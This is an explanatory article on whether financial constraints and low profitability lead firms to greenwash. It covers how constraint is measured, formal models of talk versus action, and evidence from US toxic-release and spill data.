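# Financial constraints, profitability and greenwashing

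## What counts as greenwashing, and what counts as being short of money?

Greenwashing means making a firm look kinder to the environment than its conduct warrants, whether in an advertisement, an annual report, a product label or a pledge about 2050. Because cleaner machinery costs more than making claims, economists and management scholars have asked whether firms that are short of money, or earning little, talk instead of acting, and whether firms with money to spare act. A lack of money might reduce environmental action and might increase environmental talk, but either could happen without the other. For example, a firm might cancel a new filter to save money and then say nothing about the environment. Similar questions now arise about developers of artificial intelligence (AI), which need a great deal of capital and make public claims about safety.

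### Claims, omissions and promises

Scholars have never agreed on one definition of greenwashing. Koch and Denner (2025) collected 646 definitions from 332 journal articles. Some 72% mentioned deception and 39% mentioned a gap between claims and practice, but only 11% mentioned intent. Koch and Denner also omit intent from their own definition, which is a mismatch between what an organisation communicates about the environment and what it does that makes the organisation look better than it is. (When a firm understates its record, the usual word is brownwashing.) Omitting intent makes sense when studying financial constraints, because hardly any dataset records what managers meant, and a poor firm with two people in its sustainability office may publish a patchy report without planning to mislead.

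The plainest form of greenwashing is a false claim. *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing* (Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger) gives the example of Volkswagen, which promoted its diesel cars as eco-friendly while programming them to detect an emissions test and alter the result. A regulator can refute such a claim by checking it against the facts.

Selective disclosure is harder to catch, because every statement in it may be true. BP ran advertisements about its low-carbon products without mentioning what share of its business they made up. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied this behaviour in 4,750 public companies. They measured it as the share of relevant environmental indicators that a firm publishes, minus the share of its estimated environmental damage that those indicators cover. A firm that publishes eight indicators out of ten, but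 leaves out the two that account for 80% of the damage, scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. As Lublóy and colleagues point out, the firm could halve all its pollution without changing its score, because the score measures only candour.

Firms also make promises that they do not carry out. The glossary *Greenwashing Terms, Explained* calls vague promises with no evidence behind them "futurewashing", and its main example is the distant net-zero pledge. More than a third of the world's largest companies have made net-zero commitments, according to the Erb Institute's *Are companies' ESG and net zero commitments a form of greenwashing?* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). Nobody can show such a pledge to be false on the day a firm makes it. Some pledges can never be checked. *DeepGreen* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that Chinese firms can invoke slogans such as "green development"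 without committing to anything measurable.

All of this rests on a distinction between symbolic and substantive action. Symbolic action improves a firm's image at little cost and need not change any outcome, while substantive action is costly and does change outcomes. A cement maker acts symbolically when it sets up a sustainability committee and substantively when it pays for a kiln that burns less coal. The committee is not greenwashing in itself, and it may be where the firm decides to buy the kiln. It becomes greenwashing when the firm presents it as substantive action.

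Most attempts to measure greenwashing across many firms try to put a number on that difference. The commonest is the disclosure–performance gap, which Lublóy and colleagues found in 30 of the 111 studies they reviewed:

$$\text{Gap} = \frac{D-\bar{D}}{\sigma_D} - \frac{P-\bar{P}}{\sigma_P}$$

Here *D* is the firm's disclosure score, *P* is its performance score, the barred letters are its peers' average scores, and each σ is a standard deviation, roughly how far a typical firm is from the average. Dividing by σ puts the two scores on the same scale. Suppose the peers average 40 on disclosure with a standard deviation of 10, and 60 on performance with a standard deviation of 12. A firm that scores 50 on disclosure and 54 on performance is one standard deviation above its peers on disclosure and half a standard deviation below them on performance. Its gap is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Researchers usually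 treat any gap above zero as a sign of greenwashing, although the disclosure score measures how much a firm publishes, whether flattering or not.

Another way to measure greenwashing is to count words. Xu and colleagues describe a ratio that divides the number of promotional green keywords in a report by one plus the number of keywords about real measures. A report with 30 promotional keywords and five about real measures therefore scores 30/6, or 5. The weakness of this method is that the firm itself writes the sentences about its real measures.

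### Four ways to be short of money

"Short of money" is at least as slippery as "greenwashing", and four different conditions go under the name.

A firm makes a loss when its costs over a period exceed its revenue. It has low profits when it makes a profit that is small compared with its assets or its rivals' profits. Both describe how the business has been trading, and a firm in either position may or may not be able to obtain money.

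Lamont, Polk and Saá-Requejo, in *Financial Constraints and Stock Returns*, define financial constraints as frictions that stop a firm from funding all the investments it wants to make. The firm might be unable to borrow or sell new shares. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2013), in *Do Measures of Financial Constraints Measure Financial Constraints?*, give a more precise definition based on *p*(*k*), the price a firm with *k* dollars of capital must pay for one more dollar. As a firm raises more capital, *p* barely rises if the firm is unconstrained but rises steeply if it is constrained. In the limit, nobody will supply the constrained firm with another dollar at any price.

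Financial distress means difficulty paying existing debts, with a real prospect of bankruptcy. Lamont and colleagues distinguish it from financial constraint, though they acknowledge that the two often occur together. They restricted their sample to firms with growing sales, partly to exclude distressed firms.

Two invented firms, each with $1 billion of assets, show how these conditions can occur separately. The first makes batteries. It uses up $200 million of cash a year, has no debt and holds $600 million in cash. Investors value it at four times the book value of its assets, and when it last sold shares, buyers asked for three times as many as it offered. It could raise $300 million for a cleaner plant on much the same terms as before. This firm makes a heavy loss but is financially unconstrained, at least while investors remain enthusiastic.

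The second is the cement maker. It earns a $60 million profit after interest, and its cash flow is higher, at $100 million, because some of its costs are depreciation, which uses no cash. But debt makes up 70% of its capital, it has only $20 million in the bank, and loan repayments and repairs use up nearly all its cash flow. It wants to buy the cleaner kiln, which would return 10% a year. Lenders who charged 6% on its old loans want 14% on a new one, so the firm doesn't buy the kiln. This firm is profitable but constrained. It is not in distress, because it meets every payment on time, though a bad year for construction could change that.

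Slack, in contrast to being short of money, means having more resources than current operations need, such as spare cash or unused borrowing capacity. The battery maker has some slack because there are loans it could take out but never has, while the cement maker has almost none.

### How researchers measure constraint

No company's accounts contain a line for "projects we could not fund", so researchers infer constraint from other things. Their best-known tool is the KZ index. In 1997 the economists Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales read the annual reports of 49 American manufacturers that paid low dividends or none, and judged year by year how constrained each one was. Lamont and colleagues then took a statistical model that linked those judgements to five accounting figures, across 719 observations, and used its coefficients as a formula for other firms. In the version that Hong, Kubik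 and Scheinkman (2012) use in *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, it reads:

$$KZ = -1.002\,\frac{CF}{A} - 39.368\,\frac{Div}{A} - 1.315\,\frac{C}{A} + 3.139\,Lev + 0.283\,Q$$

A higher score means a more constrained firm. *CF* is cash flow, *Div* is dividends, *C* is cash in hand and *A* is the previous year's assets. The terms for cash flow, dividends and cash have minus signs because a firm that generates cash, pays it out or holds it needs less outside funding. *Lev* is leverage, or debt as a share of debt plus shareholders' equity, and has a plus sign. *Q* is the market value of the firm divided by the book value of its assets. It also has a plus sign, on the reasoning that a firm must have good opportunities before it can be short of money for them, even though a high share price should make money easier to raise.

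With these coefficients, the battery maker scores 0.54 and the cement maker 2.38, which is the right order. If the cement maker's founding family put off the repairs and took a $50 million dividend instead, its score would drop to 0.41, below the battery maker's, although the firm would be no closer to affording its kiln. The entire drop comes from the dividend coefficient, which was estimated on firms that paid hardly any dividends.

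The index has more serious problems. Kaplan and Zingales thought that constraint was possible in only 15% of the firm-years they read, yet researchers conventionally label the top third of firms "constrained" every year, in booms and slumps alike. When Lamont and colleagues checked their sorting against the original judgements, 206 of the 324 firm-years that Kaplan and Zingales had considered probably or certainly unconstrained fell into the constrained group. (Lamont and colleagues claim only that the top third is more constrained as a group than the bottom third.) Lamont and colleagues also divided cash flow, dividends and cash by property, plant and equipment, whereas Hong and colleagues divide by total assets and keep the same coefficients. Total assets are larger, so those three terms shrink and leverage counts for more. Hong and colleagues also worry that responsible investors bid up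 the shares of well-behaved companies, which would raise *Q* and so feed good conduct into the index that is supposed to explain it.

Hadlock and Pierce (2010), in *New Evidence on Measuring Financial Constraints*, repeated the exercise of reading firms' filings, using a random sample of firms from 1995 to 2004. Their results cast serious doubt on the KZ index. Firm size and age were better predictors of financial constraints.

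The simpler measures also have problems. Some studies use leverage alone, but a firm may have a lot of debt because lenders are willing to lend to it. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist found that firms with high KZ scores, which are heavily indebted, issued bonds in 12.1% of years, compared with 7.2% for firms with low scores. Other studies treat a firm as constrained if it doesn't buy back any of its shares, on the theory that a firm returning money to shareholders is unlikely to be short of it. But a young firm with good projects would also choose not to buy back shares, even if it weren't constrained. Dividends have the same problem as a measure. Nearly 70% of firms on American exchanges between 1989 and 2011 never paid one, and Microsoft probably wasn't constrained before it paid its first in 2003.

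Bond ratings reflect an outside agency's opinion. Hong and colleagues convert Moody's grades to numbers, from 2 for the safest bonds to 23 for bonds in default, and average them for each firm. They could match only about three-quarters of the large companies in their sample to bond data. A rating is also a judgement about default, so it measures distress at least as directly as constraint.

Newer measures return to reading company filings, but use software to do it. *Redefining Financial Constraints* (Hoberg and Maksimovic, 2015) scores American annual reports for signs that a firm has trouble raising money, with separate scores for debt and shares. For *Reading between the lines*, Cho, Görtz and colleagues trained a language model on 23,687 hand-labelled passages and applied it to filings from 1993 to 2024. The model separates firms that are constrained now from firms that expect to be.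 Most constrained firms were in the second group, and the trouble they expected typically did not arrive the following year. Balance-sheet measures such as the KZ index miss these firms because they are backward-looking.

Text-based measures of financial constraints also have limits. Linn and Weagley (2024), in *Uncovering Financial Constraints*, report that the Hoberg–Maksimovic scores cover only 42% to 68% of eligible firms in a given year, and that managers may hide their difficulties to protect the share price. The second limit matters for research on greenwashing because a firm willing to misrepresent its emissions may also misrepresent its finances.

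The measures of financial constraint are only weakly correlated. Linn and Weagley find that the KZ index has a rank correlation of 0.21 with the text-based score for trouble raising money through debt, and 0.01 with the score for trouble raising it through shares. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rank firms identically, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. Two studies of "constrained firms" can therefore cover largely different companies.

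### Telling cause from coincidence

Even with a perfect measure, finding that firms short of money pollute more would not show that one causes the other, because bad management can cause both. A natural experiment avoids this problem by using an outside event that changes some firms' finances for reasons unrelated to their environmental conduct, which makes any later change in conduct easier to attribute to the money. Hong and colleagues used the internet boom of 1996–2000, when high share prices made it easier even for firms outside technology to raise capital. They dropped the technology firms and sorted the rest by how constrained they had been in 1991 and 1992, so that the boom could not affect the sorting.

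Researchers usually study such an event with a difference-in-differences comparison. They measure the change over time in the firms that the event affected most and subtract the change in the other firms over the same period. If environmental scores rise by 3 points among constrained firms and by 1 point among the rest, the estimated effect is 2 points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

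Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist used these tools to test the measures of constraint themselves. American states raised their corporate income taxes 43 times between 1989 and 2011. Interest on debt is deductible, so a higher tax rate gives profitable firms a reason to borrow more, and those that can will do so. Compared with firms in neighbouring states that did not change their taxes, the average listed firm raised its long-term debt by 1.3 percentage points of assets. Small private firms did not increase their debt, as one would expect if they were constrained. But listed firms classed as constrained by the KZ index, or by any of four other popular measures, increased theirs by between 1.2 and 2.1 points. That test had to leave out loss-making years, when there is no profit to shield from tax. A second test, based on changes in state taxes on banks, could include them and produced the same result.

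This is strong evidence against treating a high KZ score as a sign that a firm cannot raise money, but it does not discredit every measure. Linn and Weagley used machine learning to extend the text-based scores to firms whose reports the software could not read, and their version did well on tests that the older indices had failed. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist found that one group of listed firms, those with junk ratings (below investment grade), did behave as though they were constrained. These firms did not borrow more when taxes rose, and they cut their debt when local bank lending shrank. They are also the listed firms with the most reason to fear bankruptcy, so a study that uses ratings to identify constraint will also pick up a good deal of financial distress.

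## Why might a lack of money lead a firm to talk instead of act?

A firm that is short of money cannot pay for everything it wants, so buying a cleaner kiln leaves less for repairs, new machines and wages. Hong and colleagues built a simple model of this trade-off, which gives a good reason to expect less environmental action from constrained firms. The model does not include talk. Expecting these firms to talk more requires extra assumptions about who is listening, and some plausible assumptions suggest they would talk less.

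### Dividing up the cash

In the model, a firm divides its cash between capital, *K*, and "goodness", *G*. Capital means machines and buildings. Goodness means spending on social responsibility of any kind, from pollution control to philanthropy. The firm cannot spend more than it has:

$$K + G \le \Gamma$$

Γ is all the cash the firm can get hold of, including money from lenders and shareholders, so a constrained firm is one with a low Γ. In the simplest version, the firm chooses *K* and *G* to make this sum as large as possible:

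$$f(K) - K - G + v(G)$$

Here *f*(*K*) is the value of the firm's output and *v*(*G*) is the benefit of goodness. Each extra unit of capital or goodness adds less than the one before. Hong and colleagues also assume that the first unit of capital is immensely productive, while the first unit of goodness brings a limited benefit.

In an invented example, suppose output is 20√*K* and the benefit of goodness is 12 ln(1 + *G*/4), where *K* is capital, *G* is goodness and ln is the natural logarithm. An extra unit of capital then brings in 10/√*K*, and an extra unit of goodness brings in 12/(4 + *G*). The firm puts each unit of cash wherever it brings in more.

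A firm with cash of 10 spends all of it on capital, because even the tenth unit of capital brings in about 3.2, while the first unit of goodness would bring in only 3. Any firm with less than about 11.1 in cash makes the same choice, so a little extra cash in this range leaves goodness at zero.

When its cash exceeds 11.1, the firm spends on both capital and goodness. With cash of 27, it buys 25 units of capital and 2 of goodness. An extra unit of either would bring in 2 and cost only 1, so the firm would like more of both but can't pay for them. With cash of 69.6, it buys 64 units of capital and 5.6 of goodness, and an extra unit of either would bring in 1.25.

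With 108 in cash, the firm buys 100 of capital and 8 of goodness. An extra unit of either would bring in exactly what it costs, so the firm has no use for more money. With 500 in cash, it would make the same purchases and leave the rest in the bank.

Hong and colleagues predict from their model that less constrained firms spend more on goodness, and that when money becomes easier to raise, constrained firms increase their goodness by more than unconstrained firms do. In the example, if each firm had another 10 units of cash, the firm with 27 would spend about 1 more on goodness and 9 more on capital, while the firm with 108 would not change its spending on either.

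### Why the motive doesn't matter

The benefit *v*(*G*) could be extra sales to green customers, the pleasure shareholders take in giving through the company, or the praise and allies a manager gains by spending other people's money. The firm makes the same choices in each case because it only compares an extra unit of goodness with an extra unit of capital.

This makes it hard to tell whether goodness raises profit. Suppose the manager gets all the benefit, so that every unit of goodness reduces profit. The four firms above then earn profits of about 53, 73, 90 and 92, while their goodness is 0, 2, 5.6 and 8. Profit and goodness rise together because having more cash raises both. The firm with 108 would earn 100 instead of 92 if it spent nothing on goodness, but a researcher comparing the four firms might well conclude that doing good is profitable.

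The full version of the model has to assume that higher profits do not reduce the firm's desire for goodness too sharply. A company that sought regulators' favor mainly because it expected to need a rescue might violate this assumption and spend less on goodness as it grew richer.

A more practical weakness is that the model treats capital and goodness as separate purchases, but a modern kiln may be both. A constrained firm may not buy one simply because it can't afford any new kiln. Some green measures also save money quickly. Fixing a leaking steam pipe might pay for itself in three months, and a firm short of cash has more reason than a rich one to fix it. So the prediction is strongest for measures that cost a lot and save or earn the firm little or no money.

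### Slack resources

Management scholars had earlier made a similar prediction less formally. Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance--Financial Performance Link*, set out and tested slack-resources theory, which holds that good financial results leave a firm with spare resources that it can put into community relations, its employees or the environment. Their examples are the philanthropy programmes that IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation ran in good times. They add that firms "in financial trouble" may have little ability to make such discretionary investments.

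Waddock and Graves contrast this with good-management theory, in which the causation runs the other way: a firm that treats employees, customers and neighbours well performs better financially as a result. Both could be true at once, and Waddock and Graves thought their data supported both. (*Revisiting the corporate social performance‐financial performance link*, a later replication with more firms and more years, casts doubt on their findings.)

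Slack-resources theory and the Hong model predict that different firms will respond to extra money, though people often treat them as the same idea. In the model, the firm with cash of 27 has no slack, since it is turning down projects that would double its money, yet it still spends 2 on goodness. Once a firm has passed 108 and does have slack, more cash doesn't change how much it spends on goodness. Slack-resources theory, read literally, implies the opposite pattern, because firms pay for goodness out of whatever is left over. If a windfall makes already rich firms greener, that is evidence for slack-resources theory and against the model.

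Profitability is also an imperfect measure of slack. Waddock and Graves used it as one, but the cement maker that cannot afford the kiln is profitable and has almost no slack.

### Adding talk

Suppose the firm can also issue a flattering statement about its environmental record. The following illustration does not come from Hong and colleagues or any other published model. A small unit of talk costs the firm 0.1 and leads financiers to lend it 1, which it later repays without interest.

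The firm now has an extra 0.9 to spend. Let λ be the value of an extra unit of cash, after subtracting the unit itself. At cash of 27, an extra unit brings in 2, so λ is 1. At cash of 108 it brings in 1, so λ is 0. Spending the 0.9 brings in 0.9(1 + λ), and the firm then has to repay 1, which leaves:

$$\text{Gain from talk} = 0.9\lambda - 0.1$$

The firm with cash of 27 gains 0.8. The firm with 108 loses 0.1, because it has paid for a statement in order to borrow money it has no good use for. A firm with cash of about 88 would break even.

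Now add a penalty. If outsiders expose the statement with probability *q*, and exposure costs the firm *F*, the gain falls by *qF*. A one-in-five chance of losing 1 gives an expected penalty of 0.2:

| Cash (Γ) | Goodness (*G*) | Value of extra cash (λ) | Gain from talk | Gain with an expected penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.16 | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| 27 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 69.6 | 5.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
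| 108 | 8 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

A penalty of this size stops the firm with 69.6 from talking, but not the poorer firms. The firm with 27 stops only when the expected penalty exceeds 0.8. Under a weak penalty, the firms still boasting would therefore be those that did least for the environment.

Even here, scarce cash makes the poor firm both act little and talk a lot, so the talk isn't really replacing action. Talking raises money, and the firm would spend about a tenth of that money on doing good, so banning its statements would make it act slightly less. Talk replaces action only if it satisfies somebody who would otherwise have insisted on action.

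In *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?*, Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib (2024) model an investor who prefers green companies but cannot see how green a company is, so she relies on a rating agency's score. A company can raise its score by investing in real improvements or by communicating. If the investor cares only about greenness, the two are perfect substitutes. If she also penalises companies when a scandal reveals that their scores were too high, the two become complements, and a company that wants to communicate has a reason to improve as well.

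### Why would anyone believe it?

The obvious objection to the illustration is that financiers aren't easily misled. Signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed for job markets, holds that a signal is informative only if poor performers find it too expensive to copy. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, apply this to environmental claims. Buying renewable energy is a costly signal, while endorsing a voluntary reporting framework is a cheap one. In the illustration, the statement costs every firm the same 0.1, and the firms with the least goodness gain the most from it. A lender who understood this would treat a glossy statement as a sign that the firm needed money, and would not base a loan on it.

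The argument therefore holds only if lenders can't easily check a company's environmental claims, or don't try. In the model of Cartellier and colleagues, a company gets cheaper capital while its environmental score is inflated. The rating agency gradually corrects the score, and a controversy makes it drop suddenly. Companies in the model greenwash if communication costs little enough compared with real improvement, if outsiders are badly enough informed, or if the company is impatient enough. The investor's penalty reduces the amount of greenwashing but doesn't affect whether it occurs.

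A shortage of money most likely leads a firm to talk instead of act by making it impatient. A firm that can double any cash it gets today will give up a good deal of next year's reputation to get it. This is an inference, because the companies in the model differ in how impatient they are but can all raise money at some price.

In the same model, rich firms also have a reason to greenwash, because cheaper capital benefits even a company that could manage without it. In the illustration, the firm with cash of 108 keeps quiet only because a loan is all it could gain by talking. If the statement also brought in 0.2 of profit from green customers, that firm would gain 0.1 overall and would talk as well. A lack of money is therefore one of several possible motives for greenwashing, and its effect should be easier to detect in industries where the other motives are rarer.

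### Penalties and the other drivers of greenwashing

Lyon and Maxwell (2011) look more closely at penalties in *Greenwash*. In their model, a firm has two activities, and each turns out to be an environmental success worth *u* or a failure worth *d*. A firm that knows it has one of each may publish the success and hide the failure. An activist finds out and imposes a penalty *P* with probability α. The most the firm could gain from hiding the failure is *u* − *d*, so greenwashing stops altogether once the expected penalty, α*P*, reaches that amount. If a success is worth 10, a failure is worth 2, and the activist catches the firm one time in four, the penalty has to be at least 32.

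Some firms respond to pressure over greenwashing by publishing nothing. A company with a good reputation and incomplete knowledge of its own environmental record gains little from announcing a success that everyone expected, so it would rather say nothing than admit its failures as well. The pressure therefore removes some true statements along with the misleading ones, and firms that make fewer green claims are not necessarily more honest.

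Penalties for greenwashing have often been small. Delmas and Burbano (2011) report in *The Drivers of Greenwashing* that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000 and then none until 2009, when it brought five. The maximum fine was $10,000. They regard this lax and uncertain regulation as the key driver of greenwashing.

They explain only what firms say, and treat environmental performance as fixed because a firm can change its advertising much faster than its factories. They ask what leads a poor performer to speak well of its environmental record. External pressures come from customers, investors and competitors. The Swiss bank UBS, for example, adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report found that it lagged behind its rivals.

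Many of the drivers of greenwashing inside a firm have little to do with money. Managers may have publicity targets to meet, or the marketing staff may not talk to the engineers. Large, old companies also change slowly, so a chief executive can sincerely announce a change years before the company makes it. Delmas and Burbano suggest this delay may explain why the press accused BP's Bob Dudley of doing little but talk about safety after the Macondo oil-well explosion.

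Individual managers can also fool themselves. A manager who promises a green programme and means to pay for it next year will be tempted to postpone it again when the time comes. Optimism makes this worse. In a survey of new entrepreneurs that Delmas and Burbano cite, a third rated their own chance of success at 100%, though on average they gave businesses like theirs only 59%. A founder who is sure of the next round of funding may make a promise in good faith that the company never has the money to keep.

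Profitability is one of several firm characteristics in their framework, and its effect there is the opposite of the one in the illustration. A firm with high margins can more easily survive a scandal, a fine or a lawsuit, so on this view it has less to fear from being caught greenwashing.

### Three more complications

Lenders might also deter a constrained firm from making false claims. A bank that the firm borrows from every year can demand documents, send an engineer and refuse the next loan. Losing access to finance is also a much worse punishment for a firm that needs it. Suppose the bank discovers a false statement half the time, and the firm then loses 2 units of future borrowing, worth 2λ. The expected loss from talking is λ, which for the firm with cash of 27 is 1, more than the 0.8 it would gain. Whether constraint encourages or discourages false claims may therefore depend on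 whether the money comes from a bank that checks them or from scattered shareholders who read the annual report.

Financiers may also dislike green spending. Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, argue that when profits are low, managers care most about how shareholders will react, and shareholders may see environmental projects as a waste of their money. They cite research by Jacobs and colleagues in which share prices fell by an average of 0.95% after firms voluntarily cut emissions. A struggling firm would then do best to hide its environmental spending, which is called brownwashing. In the illustration, if a green statement led financiers to withdraw 1 unit of lending, the firm with cash of 27 would lose 1.2, while the firm with 108 would lose only 0.1. Constraint therefore gives a firm more reason to say what its financiers want to hear, and its effect on greenwashing depends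 on whether they welcome green claims.

On the other hand, Kim and Lyon expect growing firms to exaggerate, because they need permits to expand and regulators tend to treat a company with a green reputation more kindly. They expect close scrutiny by regulators and environmental groups to reduce both exaggeration and false modesty. Their evidence comes from American electric utilities. The battery maker, which is growing fast and losing money, would feel pressure both to exaggerate and to understate, and the theory doesn't predict which pressure would be stronger.

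The risk of a fine deters firms close to bankruptcy less, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a firm would have only 3 left after paying its existing debts, and a false claim carries a one-in-five chance of a fine of 10. A healthy firm would count that as an expected loss of 2, but this firm counts it as 0.6, because its creditors bear the rest. A gain of 0.8 from talking, the same as for the firm with cash of 27, would therefore be enough to make this firm talk but not a healthy one.

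The same reasoning applies to pollution. *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Xu and Kim, 2022) describes firms as weighing the cost of cutting emissions against possible legal liabilities. In the model in *Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty Matter for Pollution Abatement Investment* (2023), financial constraint raises the cost of cutting pollution and lowers the benefit of avoiding future penalties.

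This seems to contradict Delmas and Burbano, who argue that poorer firms have more to fear from a fine. Both can be right about different firms. A company with thin margins but some value left to protect has good reason to fear a scandal, while one that expects to fail anyway has little. Fear of exposure may therefore be greatest among firms that are short of money but not close to failure, and a study that groups constrained firms with distressed ones could average the two effects and find nothing.

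### What data can test

The arguments about action mostly agree with one another, and the arguments about talk don't:

| Argument | Action by firms short of money | Green talk by firms short of money |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness competes with capital for cash | Less | No prediction |
| Goodness comes out of slack | Less | No prediction |
| Talk attracts finance | Slightly more than if they kept quiet | More |
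| Lenders check claims | No clear prediction | Fewer false claims |
| Investors dislike green spending | Less, or hidden | Less |
| Firms near bankruptcy discount penalties | Less | More |
| Profitable firms can survive exposure | No prediction | Less |

Researchers cannot distinguish between these arguments using the usual disclosure–performance gap, because it widens equally whether a firm's performance falls by one standard deviation or its disclosure rises by one. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, for instance, use slack-resources theory to predict that higher profits narrow the gap. They add that rejecting this prediction would make greenwashing a choice by profitable firms rather than a symptom of financial distress. But profits could also have no effect on the gap because less profitable firms both act less and talk less, and the two changes cancel out.

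To test whether a firm acts, researchers need a direct measure of its conduct, such as tonnes of a pollutant, and they have to allow for its size. In the Hong model, a constrained firm has less goodness, but it also has less capital and so produces less. A constrained cement maker's total pollution could therefore fall even if it polluted more per tonne of cement. A better test would use emissions per unit of output and spending on pollution control, and track how both change after an outside event makes money easier or harder to raise.

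A test of whether financial constraints encourage greenwashing has to hold environmental conduct fixed, because greenwashing is talk in excess of what conduct warrants. An honest firm that runs short of money should publish fewer green claims, since it does less and has less to report. If firms use talk to raise money, the excess should grow in the months before they borrow or sell shares and shrink after a windfall, even as they take more action. The excess should also be smaller where lenders inspect factories, and firms should understate their green efforts where investors regard green spending as waste.

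## Do firms pollute more when money is tight?

Researchers can test whether a lack of money reduces firms' environmental action by measuring toxic releases, spills and carbon emissions, which are harder to disguise than firms' descriptions of their own records. Most of them find that firms pollute more when money is short and less when it becomes easier to raise. The size of the effect depends heavily on what polluting would cost the firm.

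### Toxic releases

Much of the evidence comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Plants in manufacturing, mining, power generation and hazardous waste treatment that have more than ten employees must report their annual releases of more than 650 chemicals, if they use enough of the chemical. Releasing toxic waste is often the cheapest way to deal with it, so a firm that needs to save money can do so by releasing more. The average American plant releases 65% of its toxic waste directly into the environment, treats 25%, and recycles or recovers most of the rest.

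Xu and Kim used the inventory for 1990 to 2014. They measured financial constraint with two scores based on the wording of company filings, one of them the Hoberg–Maksimovic score, and found that constrained firms released more. Bad management could explain that, so they also looked at three natural experiments that made money easier to come by:

- In 2004 the American Jobs Creation Act temporarily cut the tax on foreign profits brought home from 35% to 5.25%. Firms with profits parked abroad could suddenly use them.
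- When the value of a firm's real estate rises, the firm can offer more collateral and borrow more.
- When investors pour money into a mutual fund, the fund buys more shares and pushes up their prices for a while. The companies it holds can then sell new shares on better terms.

Toxic releases fell in all three cases, by between 8% and 18%, averaging about 14%. The consistency matters because the events involved different sources of money (cash, debt and shares) and affected different firms. Multinationals might have been cleaning up in 2004 for some other reason, and rising land prices might bring new neighbours who complain about the smell, but neither would explain the other results. The evidence is stronger because total releases fell even though easier money also lets firms expand, which would tend to increase releases.

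Xu and Kim also estimate how much financial constraints harm the public, using an EPA figure that each dollar cut from pollution control does $60 of harm. They assume that constrained firms cut this spending by 14%, the same percentage as the average change in releases. For the average firm, that is a cut of $7.14 million a year, which multiplied by 60 gives $428 million of harm. The calculation assumes that every dollar of pollution control is equally valuable, though a firm would presumably cut its least useful spending first if it could. Xu and Kim put the total for all firms over the whole period at about $8 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the figure for one firm because it is only 19 times as large. The estimate is best read as a sign that the harm to the public could far exceed the saving to the firm.

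Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, studied a different event. In September 2011 the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy $400 billion of long-term government bonds and sell short-term ones. This left fewer long-term government bonds for investors to buy, which should have made it cheaper for companies to issue long-term bonds of their own. Firms that usually borrowed long-term stood to gain most. Economists disagree about how much the programme lowered corporate borrowing costs overall, but earlier research had found that these firms' share prices rose and they issued more bonds.

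Goetz followed 9,978 plants from 2006 to 2016, which together produced about half of the country's toxic emissions. After the announcement, releases fell more at plants whose parent companies relied more on long-term debt. This held when Goetz compared plants in the same industry and county releasing the same chemical. Raising a parent's reliance on long-term debt by one standard deviation reduced releases by only about 1% of their standard deviation. The effect on new pollution-reduction projects was larger. The chance that a plant would start one for a given chemical rose by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 3%. Such projects can be modest, as when Boeing added valves to keep contaminated solvent apart from clean solvent so that it could use the clean solvent for longer.

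Both studies depend on plants reporting their own releases, and some plants may not report honestly. Dey (2025) finds that American firms near ecologically sensitive areas under-report their environmental impact to both regulators and investors. Under-reporting probably doesn't explain the results, because firms would have had to hide more of their pollution after they received money. If firms hide more when money is tight, the true effect of financial constraints is larger than measured. Goetz also checked readings from about 1,800 government air monitors, which don't depend on plants' own reports, and found that air pollution fell more around plants whose parent companies relied on long-term debt. This check is indirect, because the monitors track pollutants such as ozone and soot rather than the full list of chemicals in the inventory.

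### How penalties change the effect

Xu and Kim find that financial constraints increase pollution more when regulators and outside monitors are less vigilant. Small polluters respond much more than large ones, which the EPA watches more closely. Firms also shift pollution-control money from areas with looser rules to areas where the air fails national standards. Regulators monitor plants in these areas more closely and penalties are heavier, and plants there release 30% less on average.

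Goetz's results seem to conflict with the other study's finding that money matters more under weak enforcement. The new pollution-reduction projects were concentrated at plants that had faced an enforcement action in the previous five years, and Goetz found no significant increase at the others.

A simple model helps to reconcile them. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, describe a firm that can spend money on production or on preventing spills, and that pays extra to raise money from outside. It spends on prevention up to the point where:

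$$-P'(M)\,S = 1 + C'(E)$$

*M* is spending on prevention, *P* is the probability of a spill, and *S* is what a spill would cost the firm. The left side is therefore the expected cost that one more dollar of prevention avoids. *E* is the money raised from outside and *C* is the extra cost of raising it, so the right side is the full cost of one more dollar.

Suppose a safety valve costs $100,000 and would save a firm $130,000 in expected spill costs. A firm that can raise money at a full cost of $1.05 per dollar buys the valve, because it pays $105,000 to save $130,000. A firm that raises money at $1.50 per dollar does not buy it, because it would pay $150,000 for the same saving. Both firms would buy the valve if tougher penalties doubled the saving to $260,000, and neither would if lax enforcement halved it to $65,000.

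Money therefore matters most when penalties are moderate. The large polluters in Xu and Kim's data may face such heavy penalties that they control their pollution even when money is tight. The plants without enforcement actions in Goetz's data may have so little to fear that they don't start a project even when financing is cheap. This is an inference, and the two studies measured different things. Xu and Kim looked at the quantities released, while Goetz looked at whether plants started projects.

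### Spills

Cohn and Deryugina tested their model on spills reported to the US Coast Guard's National Response Center between 1990 and 2012. Companies must report their own spills, but anyone can call the centre's hotline, and third parties made 48% of the reports. Companies therefore have less control over this record than over their entries in the toxic-release database.

Firms with more cash flow had fewer spills, but the relationship was weak. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow, equal to 62% of a firm's assets in this sample, was associated with about 2% fewer spills in the same year and about 3% fewer in the next.

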